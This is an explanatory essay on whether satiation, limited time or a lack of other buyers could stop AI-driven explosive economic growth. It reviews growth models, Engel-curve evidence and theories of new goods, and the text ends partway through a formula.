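# Can demand keep up with explosive economic growth? Satiation, limited human time and other possible buyers

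## What is the demand objection to explosive growth?

Explosive growth means that world output grows by 30% a year or more, about ten times the recent rate. Some economists think that artificial intelligence able to do nearly all human work could cause it. The demand objection is the claim that limits on what people want, or have time to use, would stop such growth even if the economy could produce the goods. People who raise it can accept that robots could build robots and factories could run without staff, and still argue that output would stall because nobody would want the extra goods.

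Davidson (2021) used the 30% threshold in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, tightened it slightly by requiring world output in a given year to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a disaster does not count.

At 30% growth a year, output after t years is 1.3^t times its starting level, so it doubles in ln 2 / ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years. It grows tenfold in just under 9 years and a thousandfold in about 26. At 3% a year, doubling takes 23 years and a thousandfold rise takes about 234. The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report, writes in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"* that income per head in the United States is about 100 times the level below which people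 starve. A further thousandfold rise would therefore multiply income by ten times as much as all of human history has, within a generation. Jones thinks this very unlikely, mainly because some tasks will resist automation and new infrastructure takes time to build. Those are doubts about supply, so a person could reject them and still hold the demand objection.

### Who buys the output

Economists split gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces in a year, according to who buys it:

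GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + net exports

Consumption is what households buy to satisfy their wants. Investment is spending on machines, buildings, software and other capital. Net exports are exports minus imports, which come to zero for the world as a whole. Statisticians count goods that a firm makes but fails to sell as investment, because they add to its stocks. So every unit produced either has a buyer or joins the stock of capital.

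This holds by definition, in booms and slumps alike, so it cannot settle whether output will grow. It does show who would have to buy the extra output. In an economy with an output of 100, households and governments might buy 75 and firms invest 25. Ten years of growth at 30% would bring output to 1,379. If households and governments still bought only 75, investment would have to make up the other 1,304, or about 95% of output. Otherwise, people would produce less and the growth would not happen.

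### The case for explosive growth

The simplest model in which growth could be that fast has one input. In today's economy more machines add less and less to output when there are no more people to run them. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review what follows once machines can do the people's work too. In a fully automated economy, one in which capital (including AI and robots) can do all the work, twice the capital makes twice the output:

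Y = A × K

Y is output, K is capital, and A is the output that one unit of capital yields in a year. Trammell and Korinek describe A as the number of machines that a machine can build per year. If people save a share s of output and turn it into new capital, while a share δ of the existing capital wears out, then capital changes each year by sAK − δK. Dividing by K gives its growth rate:

growth rate = sA − δ

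Output is proportional to capital, so the two grow at the same rate. If people save a quarter of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, growth of 30% requires an A, or output per unit of capital, of 1.4. The United States produces about $29 trillion a year with a capital stock that Erdil and Besiroglu put at $70 trillion, a ratio of roughly 0.4, and workers still make much of that output. With the same saving, an A of 0.4 would give growth of 5%. The model therefore yields explosive growth only if machines produce much more per unit of capital than the economy does now, or if people save far more. If technical progress also raises A each year, growth accelerates, as in Trammell and Korinek's example of robots that double their numbers in one year and triple them in the next.

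The demand objection concerns the saving rate, s. People save because they, or someone they care about, will want the consumption later. In the standard theory of saving, consumption grows at the rate (r − ρ)/η, where r is the return on capital, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and η is the percentage by which marginal utility (the extra wellbeing from one more unit of consumption) falls when consumption rises by 1%. Suppose capital returns 62% a year and people discount the future at 2%. Consumption then grows by 30% a year if η is 2, but by only 3% if η is 20. As people near a bliss point, a level of consumption beyond which they want no more, η rises without limit and consumption growth falls toward zero.

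Trammell and Korinek show that if η is bounded, saving cannot fall fast enough to stop the acceleration that a rising A produces. A fall in saving could stop it only if η rose toward infinity quickly enough as people got richer. In these terms, the demand objection is an empirical claim about how quickly the value of extra consumption falls at incomes that hardly anyone has had.

### The objection in five premises

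Written out as an argument, the objection runs as follows.

1. People produce things, in the end, for human beings to consume.
2. People satiate in each good: past some quantity, more of it adds little or nothing to their wellbeing, so that a lower price or a higher income hardly raises what they buy.
3. New goods do not make up for this fast enough.
4. The hours in which people can consume are fixed.
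5. No other buyer fills the gap.

Therefore, at some point, people have no use for further output and stop adding to it, although they could.

Satiation in single goods does not by itself show that demand as a whole is satiated, since a family with enough refrigerators can take a holiday instead. The objection also needs the claim about new goods to reach that conclusion. Fixed hours support it independently, because a person who can afford a thousand holidays a year has time for only a few. However, fixed hours limit how much a person can consume, and do not obviously limit the quality of each hour. The premise that production is ultimately for consumption deals with investment, since a machine that makes machines is worth building only if the chain ends in something that somebody wants. The last premise has to exclude buyers such as governments, rival armies and AI systems with wants of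 their own.

The objection doesn't establish when growth would end, and much of the dispute is about the timing. Few people would deny that growth must end some day, but satiation rules out explosive growth only if it sets in early. If output grew at 30% a year for nine years before people lost interest in having more, the world would be ten times richer and explosive growth would have happened.

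The demand objection differs from two similar worries. The first is about recessions, when people want goods and firms could make them, but households and firms hold back their spending, so workers and machines stand idle. Lower interest rates or public spending can fix that, but satiation would persist even if everyone had plenty of money. The second worry is that automation will take away the wages people use to buy things. That is a question of who holds the income, and the demand objection would still apply if every household owned an equal share of the robots.

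### From Keynes to the review of Davidson's report

John Maynard Keynes gave an early version of the idea that people's wants might run out before the economy's capacity to meet them does. He began with a talk to student and economics societies in 1928, and published the essay, *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, in a British weekly in October 1930, in the middle of the slump. Keynes (1930) distinguished the slump from the long run. He called unemployment "in a world full of wants" an anomaly, and blamed it on workers losing jobs faster than industry found new uses for them and on a banking system that kept interest rates too high. In the long run, he expected living standards in the advanced countries to rise between fourfold and eightfold within a century.

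Keynes distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, whose satisfaction lifts people above their neighbours. He allowed that relative needs may be insatiable. But he expected absolute needs to be met, perhaps soon, to the point where people would prefer to devote their "further energies to non-economic purposes". He thought a fifteen-hour week would be enough to keep them content. His forecast assumed no important wars or increase in population.

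An eightfold rise over a century is growth of about 2.1% a year. At 30% a year, the same rise would take about eight years. Keynes was describing a richer world reached more slowly than in the AI forecasts. He held only part of the modern objection, because he did not think the desire to outdo others would be satiated.

In *What if There Were No Ecological Limits to Growth?*, the economist Stephen Marglin asks why Keynes's age of leisure has not come. He cites a 2005 survey in which an investment firm asked several hundred wealthy people how much they needed to feel financially secure. Those with $10 million or more gave a median of $18.1 million, and those with between half a million and a million wanted $2.4 million. Marglin takes this as a sign that wants grow with means. The survey is weaker evidence about consumption than it looks, because it asked about assets. A person may want $18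 million and never spend it, which keeps saving up but adds nothing to consumption. Marglin also observes that rich societies spend a growing amount on health care. This is more direct evidence against Keynes, because health care is hard to describe as a way of outdoing the neighbours.

Dietrich Vollrath, a growth economist who reviewed Davidson's report, brought the objection into the debate about AI most plainly. He told Davidson that the draft had left out two considerations. One was that productivity (output per unit of input) can rise without output rising as much. If productivity rose by 30% a year and only a third of that reached wages, pay would still double about every seven years. Someone who started work at 21 would earn four times as much by 35, and might retire. If people withdrew their labour and capital as fast as productivity rose, output would not grow at all.

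Vollrath also argued that people's preferences could slow growth. People want some of many different things, so when one product becomes very cheap, they buy all they want of it and spend less on it in total. Their spending shifts to products that improve slowly, and the growth rate of the whole economy approaches that of the slowest-improving product. If productivity doubled every year in one product and never changed in another, aggregate productivity growth would eventually fall to zero. He thought the economy could avoid this slowdown if AI improved every product quickly or kept inventing new kinds of product.

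Davidson had asked the reviewers for the probability of explosive growth given AI that can replace humans in all tasks. Vollrath put it at "Like 0% low" for output and perhaps 20% for productivity, and he borrowed a line from the economist Alex Tabarrok, "The growth rate in heaven is zero." Davidson pressed him with the A-times-K case, in which people can stop working without any loss of production. Vollrath accepted that the formula was probably right eventually, but replied that people might then choose to hold less capital, asking, "How many robot servants can one family use?" In that case s would fall to δ/A, the share that just replaces what wears out, which is under 4% of output with the figures used above.

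Judging by the rest of the correspondence, Vollrath's near-zero figure seems to me to go further than his argument. After Davidson brought up the world's poor, the consumption of today's richest people and military rivalry, Vollrath said he was sure productivity would reach a maximum, but was open to that maximum being 100 or even 1,000 times today's level, and decades or centuries away. At 30% growth a year, the world would pass 100 times today's level in under 18 years and 1,000 times in about 26. A ceiling that high leaves room for a long spell of explosive growth unless the drag on the way up is already strong, and Vollrath called the strength of the drag an open question. Vollrath (2023), in *Economic Growth Blog*, still did not soften the verdict, heading a later post with the question whether AI would cause explosive growth and writing underneath, "The answer is No."

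Erdil and Besiroglu, writing two years after Davidson, examined nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation, scarce land and energy, slow automation and physical limits. Satiation is not among them. The closest is people's preference for goods and services provided in person, which they judge "very unlikely" to block explosive growth. The formula for consumer wellbeing behind this judgement leaves no room for general satiation. It lets people tire of one good relative to others, but doubling their consumption of everything doubles their measured wellbeing, at any level of income. This assumption is common and convenient, but it rules out the problem that worried Vollrath.

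Erdil and Besiroglu address the objection more directly when they discuss a growing stock of AI workers. If the AI systems' own consumption does not count as output, then adding more of them must raise consumption per person, which they concede may be harder to achieve than adding people to the world. They see "some kernel of truth" in the criticism, and think it would make explosive growth significantly harder if AI failed to speed up research. They respond that average incomes could rise a great deal before reaching those of the richest residents. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do most or all of the work in the economy, and that a probability below 20% would be unreasonably low. Vollrath had put the probability at roughly zero when asked nearly the same question.

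## Do people stop buying more of a good as they get richer?

Since the 1850s, economists have studied how spending on a good changes with income, so there is plenty of evidence about satiation in single goods. This evidence supports the demand objection fairly well for narrow goods such as milk or cotton cloth, but it is much weaker for broad categories such as food, clothing or services. The point at which households stop buying more has also often risen.

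### Engel's law

An Engel curve shows how a household's spending on one good varies with its income, at fixed prices. It is named after Ernst Engel, a German statistician who in 1857 published an analysis of the budgets of Belgian working families. Nourishment, which included drink and tobacco, took up 71% of spending for families on poor relief, 67% for poor families who supported themselves, and 62% for comfortable families. Engel concluded that the poorer a family is, the larger the share of its spending goes to nourishment. Economists call this Engel's law, and it has held up well. The economist Hendrik Houthakker found only one exception, in the Indian city of Bhopal, according to *Unpacking Household Engel Curves*.

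Suppose a household's income doubles from $50,000 to $100,000 and its food spending rises 40%, from $10,000 to $14,000. Food's share of income falls from 20% to 14%. The income elasticity of food, the percentage by which purchases change when income rises by 1%, is ln 1.4 / ln 2, or about 0.49. Economists call a good a necessity if this number is below 1 and a luxury if it is above 1.

In Engel's Belgian figures, the comfortable families spent 87% more in total than the families on relief and 65% more on nourishment, which gives an elasticity of about 0.8. *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2020) estimates an elasticity of 0.37 for agricultural goods in the average American household. Nourishment and agricultural goods are not exactly the same category, but both elasticities are well above zero, so richer households still spent more on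 food in both places.

The change over time is easier to see in jobs. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do now, as the economist Alex Imas notes in *What will be scarce?* Americans ate at least as much as before, but each farmer grew far more, food became cheaper, and people spent most of their extra income on other things.

### A falling share, a ceiling and a bliss point

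Spending on a good can keep growing while its share of income falls. If the household's income kept doubling and its food spending rose by 40% each time, after ten doublings it would have an income of $51 million and spend about $289,000 on food. That would be 0.6% of its income, and its food spending would still be rising.

Chai and Moneta (2014), in *Escaping Satiation Dynamics*, distinguish a slowdown, in which the income elasticity declines as income rises, from satiation, in which spending stays below some amount however rich the household becomes. A slowdown is necessary for satiation but not sufficient. Food spending would satiate if, for example, a household started with a $10,000 food bill and the first doubling of its income added $4,000, the next $2,000, the next $1,000 and so on, because the bill would never pass $18,000.

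A household can also reach a ceiling in food while it is nowhere near its bliss point, and Engel curves are poorly suited to finding that point. Most studies plot spending on one good against the household's total spending, and the shares of all goods must add up to 100%. The income elasticities, weighted by those shares, therefore have to average exactly 1:

s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ + … = 1

where s is a good's share of spending and e its elasticity. If food takes 20% of spending and has an elasticity of 0.49, everything else must have an average elasticity of about 1.13. This would be true even if the household cared very little for the other things it bought. A flat curve for one good shows that people put their extra money elsewhere. It does not show how much they value what they get for it, and a household at its bliss point would simply leave income unspent.

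### Light, cotton, steel and cars

Technology makes people richer and goods cheaper, and a low enough price could satiate people just as a high enough income could. Artificial light is a popular example. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, cites the economist Luis Garicano's account that lighting a home cost a day's wage in 1800 and that the real price of light had fallen by a factor of 40,000 by the 1990s. People did not buy 40,000 times as much light, so lighting became a tiny part of the economy. Imas concludes that the demand for light is finite.

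That may be true, but the price alone is not enough to show it. If people had bought 4,000 times as much light, their spending on it would still have fallen by nine-tenths, and few would call a 4,000-fold rise satiation. Showing that demand reached a ceiling requires evidence of how the amount people bought changed as the price fell.

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, estimated demand per person for the products of three American industries over about a century. From those estimates he calculated each product's price elasticity, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%.

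| Product | Early price elasticity | Late price elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

When the elasticity is above 1, a lower price raises total spending on the good. In 1810 a 1% price cut raised cotton purchases by about 2.1%. By 1995 the same cut raised them by only 0.02%, so the industry's revenue fell by nearly 1%. Employment rose and then fell as the elasticity declined. During the nineteenth century, output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills hired more people. The industry weaving cotton and synthetic cloth had over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, although imports account for some of that loss.

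Bessen explains the pattern by supposing that a buyer has many uses for a good and values some more than others. Suppose someone could use ten yards of cloth a year, the first worth $10 to them, the next $9, and so on down to $1 for the last. They buy every yard that is worth more than its price:

- At $8.50 a yard they buy two yards and spend $17.
- At $5.50 they buy five and spend $27.50.
- At 50 cents they buy all ten and spend $5.

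Below $1, no price cut sells another yard. With uses spread smoothly over many values, the price elasticity at price p is

p × f(p) / (1 − F(p))

where f(p) is the density of uses worth p, and 1 − F(p) is the share of uses worth more than p. Bessen proves that this starts above 1 at high prices and ends below 1 at low ones for several common distributions, including the normal and the lognormal. The lognormal version accounts for at least 98% of the variation in demand per person for each of the three products.

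Bessen calls the elasticities "very rough", and the model builds in a ceiling on demand by giving each buyer a limited set of uses. The late estimates are still useful evidence, since prices kept falling and purchases hardly responded. A more important weakness here is that the model leaves out close substitutes, so someone who switches from cotton to polyester will look satiated in cotton.

These industries took about one to two centuries to go from elastic to inelastic demand. American income per head rose about thirtyfold between 1810 and 2011. At 30% growth a year, incomes would rise that much in 13 years, so demand for goods that people now want much more of could become inelastic very quickly. Bessen writes that demand for many financial and health services may be highly elastic today, but if AI cuts their cost fast, those markets could become saturated too, perhaps after a couple of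 decades.

### What British households did

Bessen's figures describe whole markets. To see whether individual households' spending on a good levels off as they get richer, Chai and Moneta compared richer and poorer British households in the Family Expenditure Survey, which interviewed about 7,000 households a year. They used the 1974, 1986 and 2001 surveys and looked at 18 categories of spending, from sugar and beef to furniture and telephones. They estimated the shape of the Engel curve from the data, whereas many earlier studies assumed a formula for it, and some of those formulas force the curve to level off.

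A category counted as weakly satiated if the estimated slope of its curve fell to zero at some level of income, and as strongly satiated if the confidence interval around the slope also fell to zero. In 1974 all 18 categories were at least weakly satiated, and five were strongly satiated: footwear, furniture, audiovisual equipment, domestic services and telephone services. By 2001 only beef, soft drinks and footwear were strongly satiated, and four categories showed no satiation.

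Satiation was common, but it did not last. A forecast based on the 1974 curve for telephone services would have missed mobile phones, answering machines and internet access. The level at which spending on clothing stopped rising with income nearly quadrupled between 1974 and 2001, after inflation. Audiovisual equipment became cheaper relative to other goods, which should have brought more households up to the old ceiling, but the ceiling rose instead. Some ceilings fell, including the one for milk, which dropped to about a fifth of its earlier level.

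Moneta and Chai (2014), in *The evolution of Engel curves and its implications for structural change theory*, reached a similar view using the same survey. They found that Engel curves flatten for a wide range of goods, but that their shapes change over time along with the distribution of income. They therefore doubt that a flattening curve can predict when demand for a good will slow.

Neither result shows why the ceilings moved. Chai and Moneta suspect that firms facing a slowdown improve their products, and they offer tentative support, but their method cannot separate the effect of these improvements from the effects of changes in prices or inequality. The surveys also include few very rich households, so the curves are least reliable at the incomes where satiation would matter most.

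### Quantity, quality and the width of a category

In the British data, the answer also depends on how broadly one defines a good. Between 1974 and 2001 the curves for beef, pork, milk, sugar and soft drinks all moved down, but the curve for food as a whole held steady and drifted slightly upward, because households moved their money to other foods. Chai and Moneta cite a historical study which found that when demand for sugar slowed, firms introduced artificial sweeteners, and spending per person on sweeteners of all kinds kept rising.

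Quality has a similar effect. A person can eat only so much, but can pay for a better dinner. Chai and Moneta also report a study of Russian households in which the quantity of food levelled off while demand rose for new varieties and better quality. The same difference between quantity and quality may explain the contrast between American purchases of cotton cloth, which had almost stopped responding to price by 1995, and British spending on clothes, whose ceiling kept rising. The two findings come from different countries and methods, but they are compatible because a household can pay much more for garments without using much more fabric.

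Spending is usually a better guide than physical quantity to whether demand can keep up with growth, because GDP measures the value of output. Nobody wants fifty refrigerators or a hundred thousand calories a day, but these examples only show limits on quantity. For the demand objection to hold, people would also have to lose interest in better refrigerators and better food.

### Income and price effects between sectors

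Satiation is even harder to find in categories as wide as whole sectors. As countries grow richer, workers leave farms for factories, and later most of them work in services. Comin and colleagues asked how much of this shift comes from income and how much from prices. The income effect is that richer people want proportionally more services and less food. The price effect, which Vollrath relied on, is that productivity grows faster in farming and manufacturing than in services, so spending and jobs shift toward services.

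The two are hard to separate because countries get richer while their relative prices are changing. Some earlier studies used formulas in which the effect of income on the pattern of demand fades as people get richer, and this leaves prices to explain most of what happens later. Comin and colleagues used a formula in which it never fades. For agriculture or services, which i stands for, it gives employment relative to manufacturing, m:

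log(Lᵢ/Lₘ) = (1 − σ) log(pᵢ/pₘ) + (1 − σ)(εᵢ − 1) log C + a constant for each country and sector

L is employment, p is price and C is real consumption. The parameter σ measures how readily people switch to a sector when its relative price falls, and εᵢ measures how strongly demand for that sector grows with income, compared with manufacturing. The first term is the price effect and the second is the income effect.

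They estimated the parameters from changes within 39 countries after the Second World War. For the whole sample, σ was 0.57, ε for agriculture was 0.02 and ε for services was 1.17. So if real consumption rises by 1% and relative prices stay the same, employment relative to manufacturing falls by about 0.42% in agriculture and rises by about 0.07% in services.

Comin and colleagues then put each country's actual prices and consumption into the equation and measured how much each term varied over time. For agriculture against manufacturing, income effects accounted for 98% of the predicted change and price effects for 2%. For services against manufacturing, prices alone accounted for 27% and income alone for 84%. These add up to more than 100% because income and prices moved together. Even if all of the overlap is attributed to prices, 73% remains for income, so they conclude that income effects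 explain over 73% of the shift. Their 2019 draft put it at over 75%, the figure Imas repeats.

Mestieri's lecture slides, *Structural Transformation*, give another reason to doubt that price changes caused most of the shift in spending from goods to services. Spending on services relative to goods has moved together with the relative quantity bought. If services had grown only because they became more expensive, relative spending would have risen while relative quantity fell.

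The split between income and price effects is less certain than a single percentage suggests. The economist Timo Boppart, using American data and a different formula, found the two about equally important. Comin and colleagues attribute part of the gap to Boppart's formula, in which demand for services becomes less responsive to price as the economy grows, and part to his use of two sectors instead of three. Their 73% is also a share of what their model predicts, and for services the variance of those predictions is only 57% of the actual variance.

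The demand objection depends on how demand behaves at high incomes. Comin and colleagues found no significant difference between American households above and below the median income in how strongly demand shifted between sectors as spending rose. Across countries, the income elasticity of agricultural goods in 2000 was 0.57 for Tanzania and 0.55 for the much richer Netherlands. For manufactured goods it was 1.15 in Tanzania, where they were a luxury, and 0.95 in the Netherlands, where they were a necessity. None of these elasticities is close to zero, so demand for both kinds of goods still rose with income. However, the data stop at the incomes of today's rich countries, and explosive growth would soon raise incomes far above that level.

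### Goods in order of urgency

People can stop buying more of many narrow goods while their total spending keeps growing if they want goods in a definite order. Economists call such preferences hierarchic, and Kiminori Matsuyama (2002) and Reto Foellmi and Josef Zweimüller (2008) built models on them. As Bessen describes the idea, people with rising incomes satiate their demand for the products they already buy and move on to products further down the list.

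In a simplified version, goods are ranked by urgency, each costs $1, and every household buys one unit of each in order until its money runs out. Three households have incomes of $2, $4 and $8, so only the richest buys good number 5. When all incomes double, to $4, $8 and $16, two households buy it. After another doubling all three do, and further growth doesn't increase its sales. The good has gone from a luxury to a mass-market product to a necessity with satiated demand, although nobody's preferences have changed.

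Total spending doubles from $14 to $28 and again to $56, even though every household is satiated in everything it already buys. By the second doubling, the richest household buys good number 20, which nobody bought before. If producers can make a good more cheaply as they sell more of it, its price falls and poorer households can afford it sooner.

Chai and Moneta found signs of such an order. In the 1974 survey, the slope of the Engel curve for food was already falling among the poorest households. The slope for clothing began to fall at higher incomes, and the slope for domestic services at even higher ones. The 2001 curves were similar, except that demand for domestic services picked up again among the richest households. This evidence is limited because they compared only three categories.

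Bessen has two objections to using the hierarchy to explain the rise and fall of particular industries. First, the timing of their growth fits inventions better than it fits satiation of demand for other goods. Cotton consumption soared after the power loom reached American mills in 1814, steel after the Bessemer process arrived in 1856, and cars after Henry Ford's assembly line of 1913. Second, prices changed much more than incomes did. Between 1810 and 2011, income per head rose thirtyfold, while the real price of cotton textiles fell by a factor of about a thousand.

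The fixed amounts are also too rigid, given how far the ceiling on clothing moved. The hierarchy can accommodate this if a better coat counts as a separate good further down the list, but then total spending can keep growing only if the list does. If the list in the example ended at good number 16, the richest household would have $16 it did not want to spend after the second doubling, and the other two would reach the same point within two more doublings. Evidence about existing goods cannot show how long the real list is.

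## Can new goods keep total demand from running out?

Even if people had all they wanted of every existing good, total spending could keep growing as long as new goods kept appearing. The demand objection therefore depends on whether firms would invent new goods too slowly or people would take too long to want them.

### A market that stops inventing

Saint-Paul (2017), in *Secular Satiation*, studies whether an economy would invent enough goods to escape satiation. A person who consumes an amount c of any one good gets wellbeing of

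u(c) = c − βc²/2

The wellbeing a person gets from a good rises until consumption, c, reaches 1/β, the bliss point for that good, and falls afterwards. If β is 1, the best amount is one unit, which is worth 0.5. Wellbeing adds up across goods, so a person with one unit of each of N goods has a wellbeing of N/2, which keeps rising as new goods are added.

Saint-Paul first considers a planner who wants to make people as well off as possible over time. Suppose the economy produces one unit of each of 100 goods, so everyone is satiated, and inventing another good takes a one-time 10 units of output. The planner can free up that output by cutting consumption of every good by 10% for a year. Each good then yields 0.495 units of wellbeing instead of 0.5, a total loss of 0.5. From the next year, people can spread the same 100 units over 101 goods, which raises wellbeing by about 0.495 every year.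 About one year of this gain offsets the loss, because people near satiation lose very little when they consume slightly less.

In the long run the planner never lets consumption of each good rise above the level at which

(βγ/2)c² = ρ(1 − βc)

where γ is the number of goods that one unit of research spending creates and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. The left side is the yearly gain from putting one more unit into research, and the right side is the yearly cost of consuming one unit less. At the bliss point the right side is zero and the left side is not, so the planner always starts inventing before people are satiated.

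In a market, firms invent goods for profit. An inventor has a patent and sells the good at a price µ, which is above the production cost of 1. With an interest rate of r, the invention is worth making only if

(µ − 1)c / r ≥ 1/γ

In the example, a 20% markup on one unit earns 0.2 a year on an outlay of 10, a return of 2%. Nobody will invent anything while the interest rate is above 2%, even though the new good would add almost 0.5 a year to wellbeing. The inventor has to pay the full market price for the last bit of output that research would use up, although satiated people place no value on it.

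Expectations then determine where the economy ends up. If people expect many new goods, they save more because they expect to have better uses for money later. This lowers the interest rate, which makes inventing the goods profitable, so firms invent them. If people expect few new goods, they save only enough to reach the bliss point in the goods they know. The interest rate stays high and firms don't invent. Saint-Paul proves that, under some conditions, an economy can follow either path from the same starting capital. The path with more invention ends with more capital and more goods, but people consume less of each good.

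If an economy has settled into satiation and no one is inventing anything, a one-time rise in productivity reduces output in the long run. People need fewer machines to produce the amount they want, so they don't replace some that wear out. This resembles Vollrath's suggestion that families might choose to hold less capital.

However, that dead end disappears if productivity keeps rising, because the interest rate falls until invention is profitable. The economy can then grow even though people are satiated with every existing good. If they work fixed hours, it grows as fast as the economy that avoids satiation. If they can choose their hours, Saint-Paul finds two possible futures, a "consumer society" and a "leisure society" in which working time shrinks toward zero. Suppose technical progress supports growth of 3% a year, inventors selling to satiated customers would earn 8%, and people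 discount the future at 4%. In the leisure society, satiation then slows growth to 2 × 3 − (8 − 4) = 2% a year, while hours fall by 1% a year.

Two features of the model limit what it shows about explosive growth. First, each new good adds as much to wellbeing as the one before, so wellbeing grows as fast as the number of goods. The path without satiation is then well defined only if people discount the future at a higher rate than the economy grows. At 30% growth, they would have to discount it by more than 30% a year, or they would always gain by putting off consumption. Second, people in the model become satiated in all goods at once, whereas the British households' spending levelled off at different incomes for different goods. Saint-Paul cites the shifts in those households' Engel curves as consistent with the model, but acknowledges that this evidence can't establish whether the economy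 could instead have followed a path to satiation.

### Sectors that rise and level off

In *Engel's Treadmill* (Bohr, Mestieri and Yavuz, 2023), individual sectors level off while the whole economy grows at a constant rate. As households get richer, they shift their spending from necessities toward luxuries. Firms invent where the market is expanding, so new products make the next luxuries cheaper just as people start to want them. That raises real income, and households shift their spending further toward luxuries.

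In the version with the strongest income effects, a sector's income elasticity is

ε / C

where ε is the sector's rank on the way from necessity to luxury and C is the household's real consumption. For a sector ranked 10, the elasticity is 2 when C is 5, so spending on it grows twice as fast as total spending. When C reaches 10, the elasticity is 1 and the sector's share of spending peaks. By the time C is 40 the elasticity has fallen to 0.25, and spending on the sector has nearly stopped growing. Households are by then putting most of their extra money into sectors with higher ranks.

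Bohr and colleagues divided the United States and five other economies into 12 sectors and found that the sectors peaked in much the same order everywhere, with a correlation of 0.82 between the American ranking and the others. Sectors with higher income elasticities tended to peak later. They also found that, across 150 categories of American consumer spending since the late 1950s, prices fell more, on average, for goods that people buy more of as they get richer. Patents also grew faster in industries with higher income elasticities.

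This evidence supports the claim that demand moves from one sector to the next and that invention follows it. It can't show that there will always be a next sector, which Bohr and colleagues assume by making the range of sectors endless. They also assume that research becomes easier as knowledge accumulates, at exactly the rate needed for steady growth.

Aoki and Yoshikawa's *Demand Creation and Economic Growth* (1999) also starts from the observation that a product's sales grow quickly at first and then stop growing. In their model, new products change people's preferences and so create demand, which leads firms to invest. Saint-Paul points out that, in the 2002 published version, people always benefit from more of any good, and new products arrive at a rate set outside the model. Aoki and Yoshikawa therefore explain how new products sustain growth, but not whether an economy of satiated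 consumers would produce them.

### Better versions of the same good

Firms can also keep people spending by improving goods that already exist. Sun and Tian (2023), in *No pain, no gain*, build on Saint-Paul's formula and ask why people satiate at all. Their answer is that consumption is a burden as well as a pleasure: food has to be digested, and a machine takes effort to use. More of a good adds to the burden, while better quality reduces it. One of their illustrations is

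U = m − 0.02m²/q

where m is quantity and q is quality. The best quantity is 25q. If quality doubles from 1 to 2, the most that a person wants rises from 25 to 50, and wellbeing at that point doubles from 12.5 to 25. Sun and Tian don't estimate the burden for real goods. They also show that if it rises steeply enough with quantity, demand ends up close to saturation even under a planner, which is less optimistic than Saint-Paul's result.

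There is some evidence that richer people buy higher-quality goods. Mark Bils and Peter Klenow found in 2001 that households with higher incomes spend a larger share of their money on better versions of goods. *A Theory of Endogenous Degrowth and Environmental Sustainability* (Aghion, Boppart and colleagues, 2025) uses this finding in a model where growth shifts from quantity to quality. Necessities in the model consist mostly of materials, while luxuries contain more services and buyers care more about their quality. As incomes rise, firms shift research from increasing output to improving quality. Physical production settles at a finite level, and quality improves without limit. A gourmet restaurant, for example, has a similar environmental footprint to a fast-food outlet but sells a much more expensive meal.

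In American survey data, households earning $80,000 to $100,000 spent about 67% of their budgets on services in 2002 and 75% in 2017, counting the services that go into making goods. Richer households also spend a larger share on services than poorer ones in any given year. These figures fit the model, but they are only indirect evidence about quality, since the share may be growing because services are becoming relatively expensive. The unlimited rise in quality follows from the model's assumptions about research, and no data could yet confirm it. Aghion and colleagues think that statisticians miss much of the improvement in services, so GDP could understate this kind of growth.

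### A ceiling that moves

Estimates of how wellbeing depends on consumption often imply that wellbeing has a ceiling, and people in rich countries may already be close to it. In the talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell argues that such estimates apply only to the goods available when economists make them. He imagines a society he calls the Golden Horde, whose only consumption good is horses. Its economists would find that wellbeing rises toward a limit as people get more horses. Yet a middle-class person today seems better off than anyone could be with any number of horses and nothing else. Trammell compares people of the same social rank to exclude the pleasure of being a great khan.

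Horii (2025, *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*) makes the same point by asking readers whether they would choose to live 200 years ago with as much money as they liked. If someone would refuse, perhaps because no amount of money could buy effective medicine then, no finite rise in income can measure how much better off they are today.

Trammell's formula makes wellbeing depend on total consumption, C, and on the number of different kinds of good, L. With a simple choice of numbers it is

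U = L × (1 − L/C)

as long as C is at least L. With 10 kinds of good and consumption of 100, wellbeing is 9. Raising consumption tenfold brings it only to 9.9, because the ceiling is 10. Doubling the kinds of good to 20, with consumption still at 100, brings it to 16 and raises the ceiling to 20.

This result requires the new goods to be poor substitutes for the old ones. Trammell says that a loaf of bread twice the usual size doesn't raise the ceiling, because people could already buy two loaves. Most growth models with new products make them good substitutes for existing ones, so enough of the old goods can always make up for the lack of new ones. Trammell accepts that real products are of both kinds.

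The formula also changes how much people want to save. If the range of goods grows along with consumption, an extra dollar doesn't lose value, because people have more things to spend it on. *New goods and asset prices* (Scanlon 2019) likewise finds that growth in the number of product groups strengthens the reason to save. Financial behaviour gives the argument some support. When people choose between shares and bonds, they act as if extra consumption loses value quickly, but when they save for a richer future, they act as if it loses value slowly. New products would explain the difference, because the range of goods is fixed at any one moment but grows over the years. Habit or a wish to keep up with the neighbours would explain it too, and Trammell doesn't claim that new products are the main cause.

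Surveys of happiness or life satisfaction cannot show whether new goods raise the ceiling. Rich and poor respondents in the same year choose from roughly the same goods, so comparing them traces one curve and misses any upward shift. The answers are also only indirect evidence about spending. A rich person may be happier because of security or status without wanting to buy anything more, and people keep paying for conveniences they no longer notice.

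### How fast people would have to change what they buy

Trammell's argument gives one measure of how quickly new goods would have to appear. An expanding range of goods adds a term to the formula for consumption growth in the standard theory of saving:

consumption growth = growth in the range of goods + (r − ρ)/η

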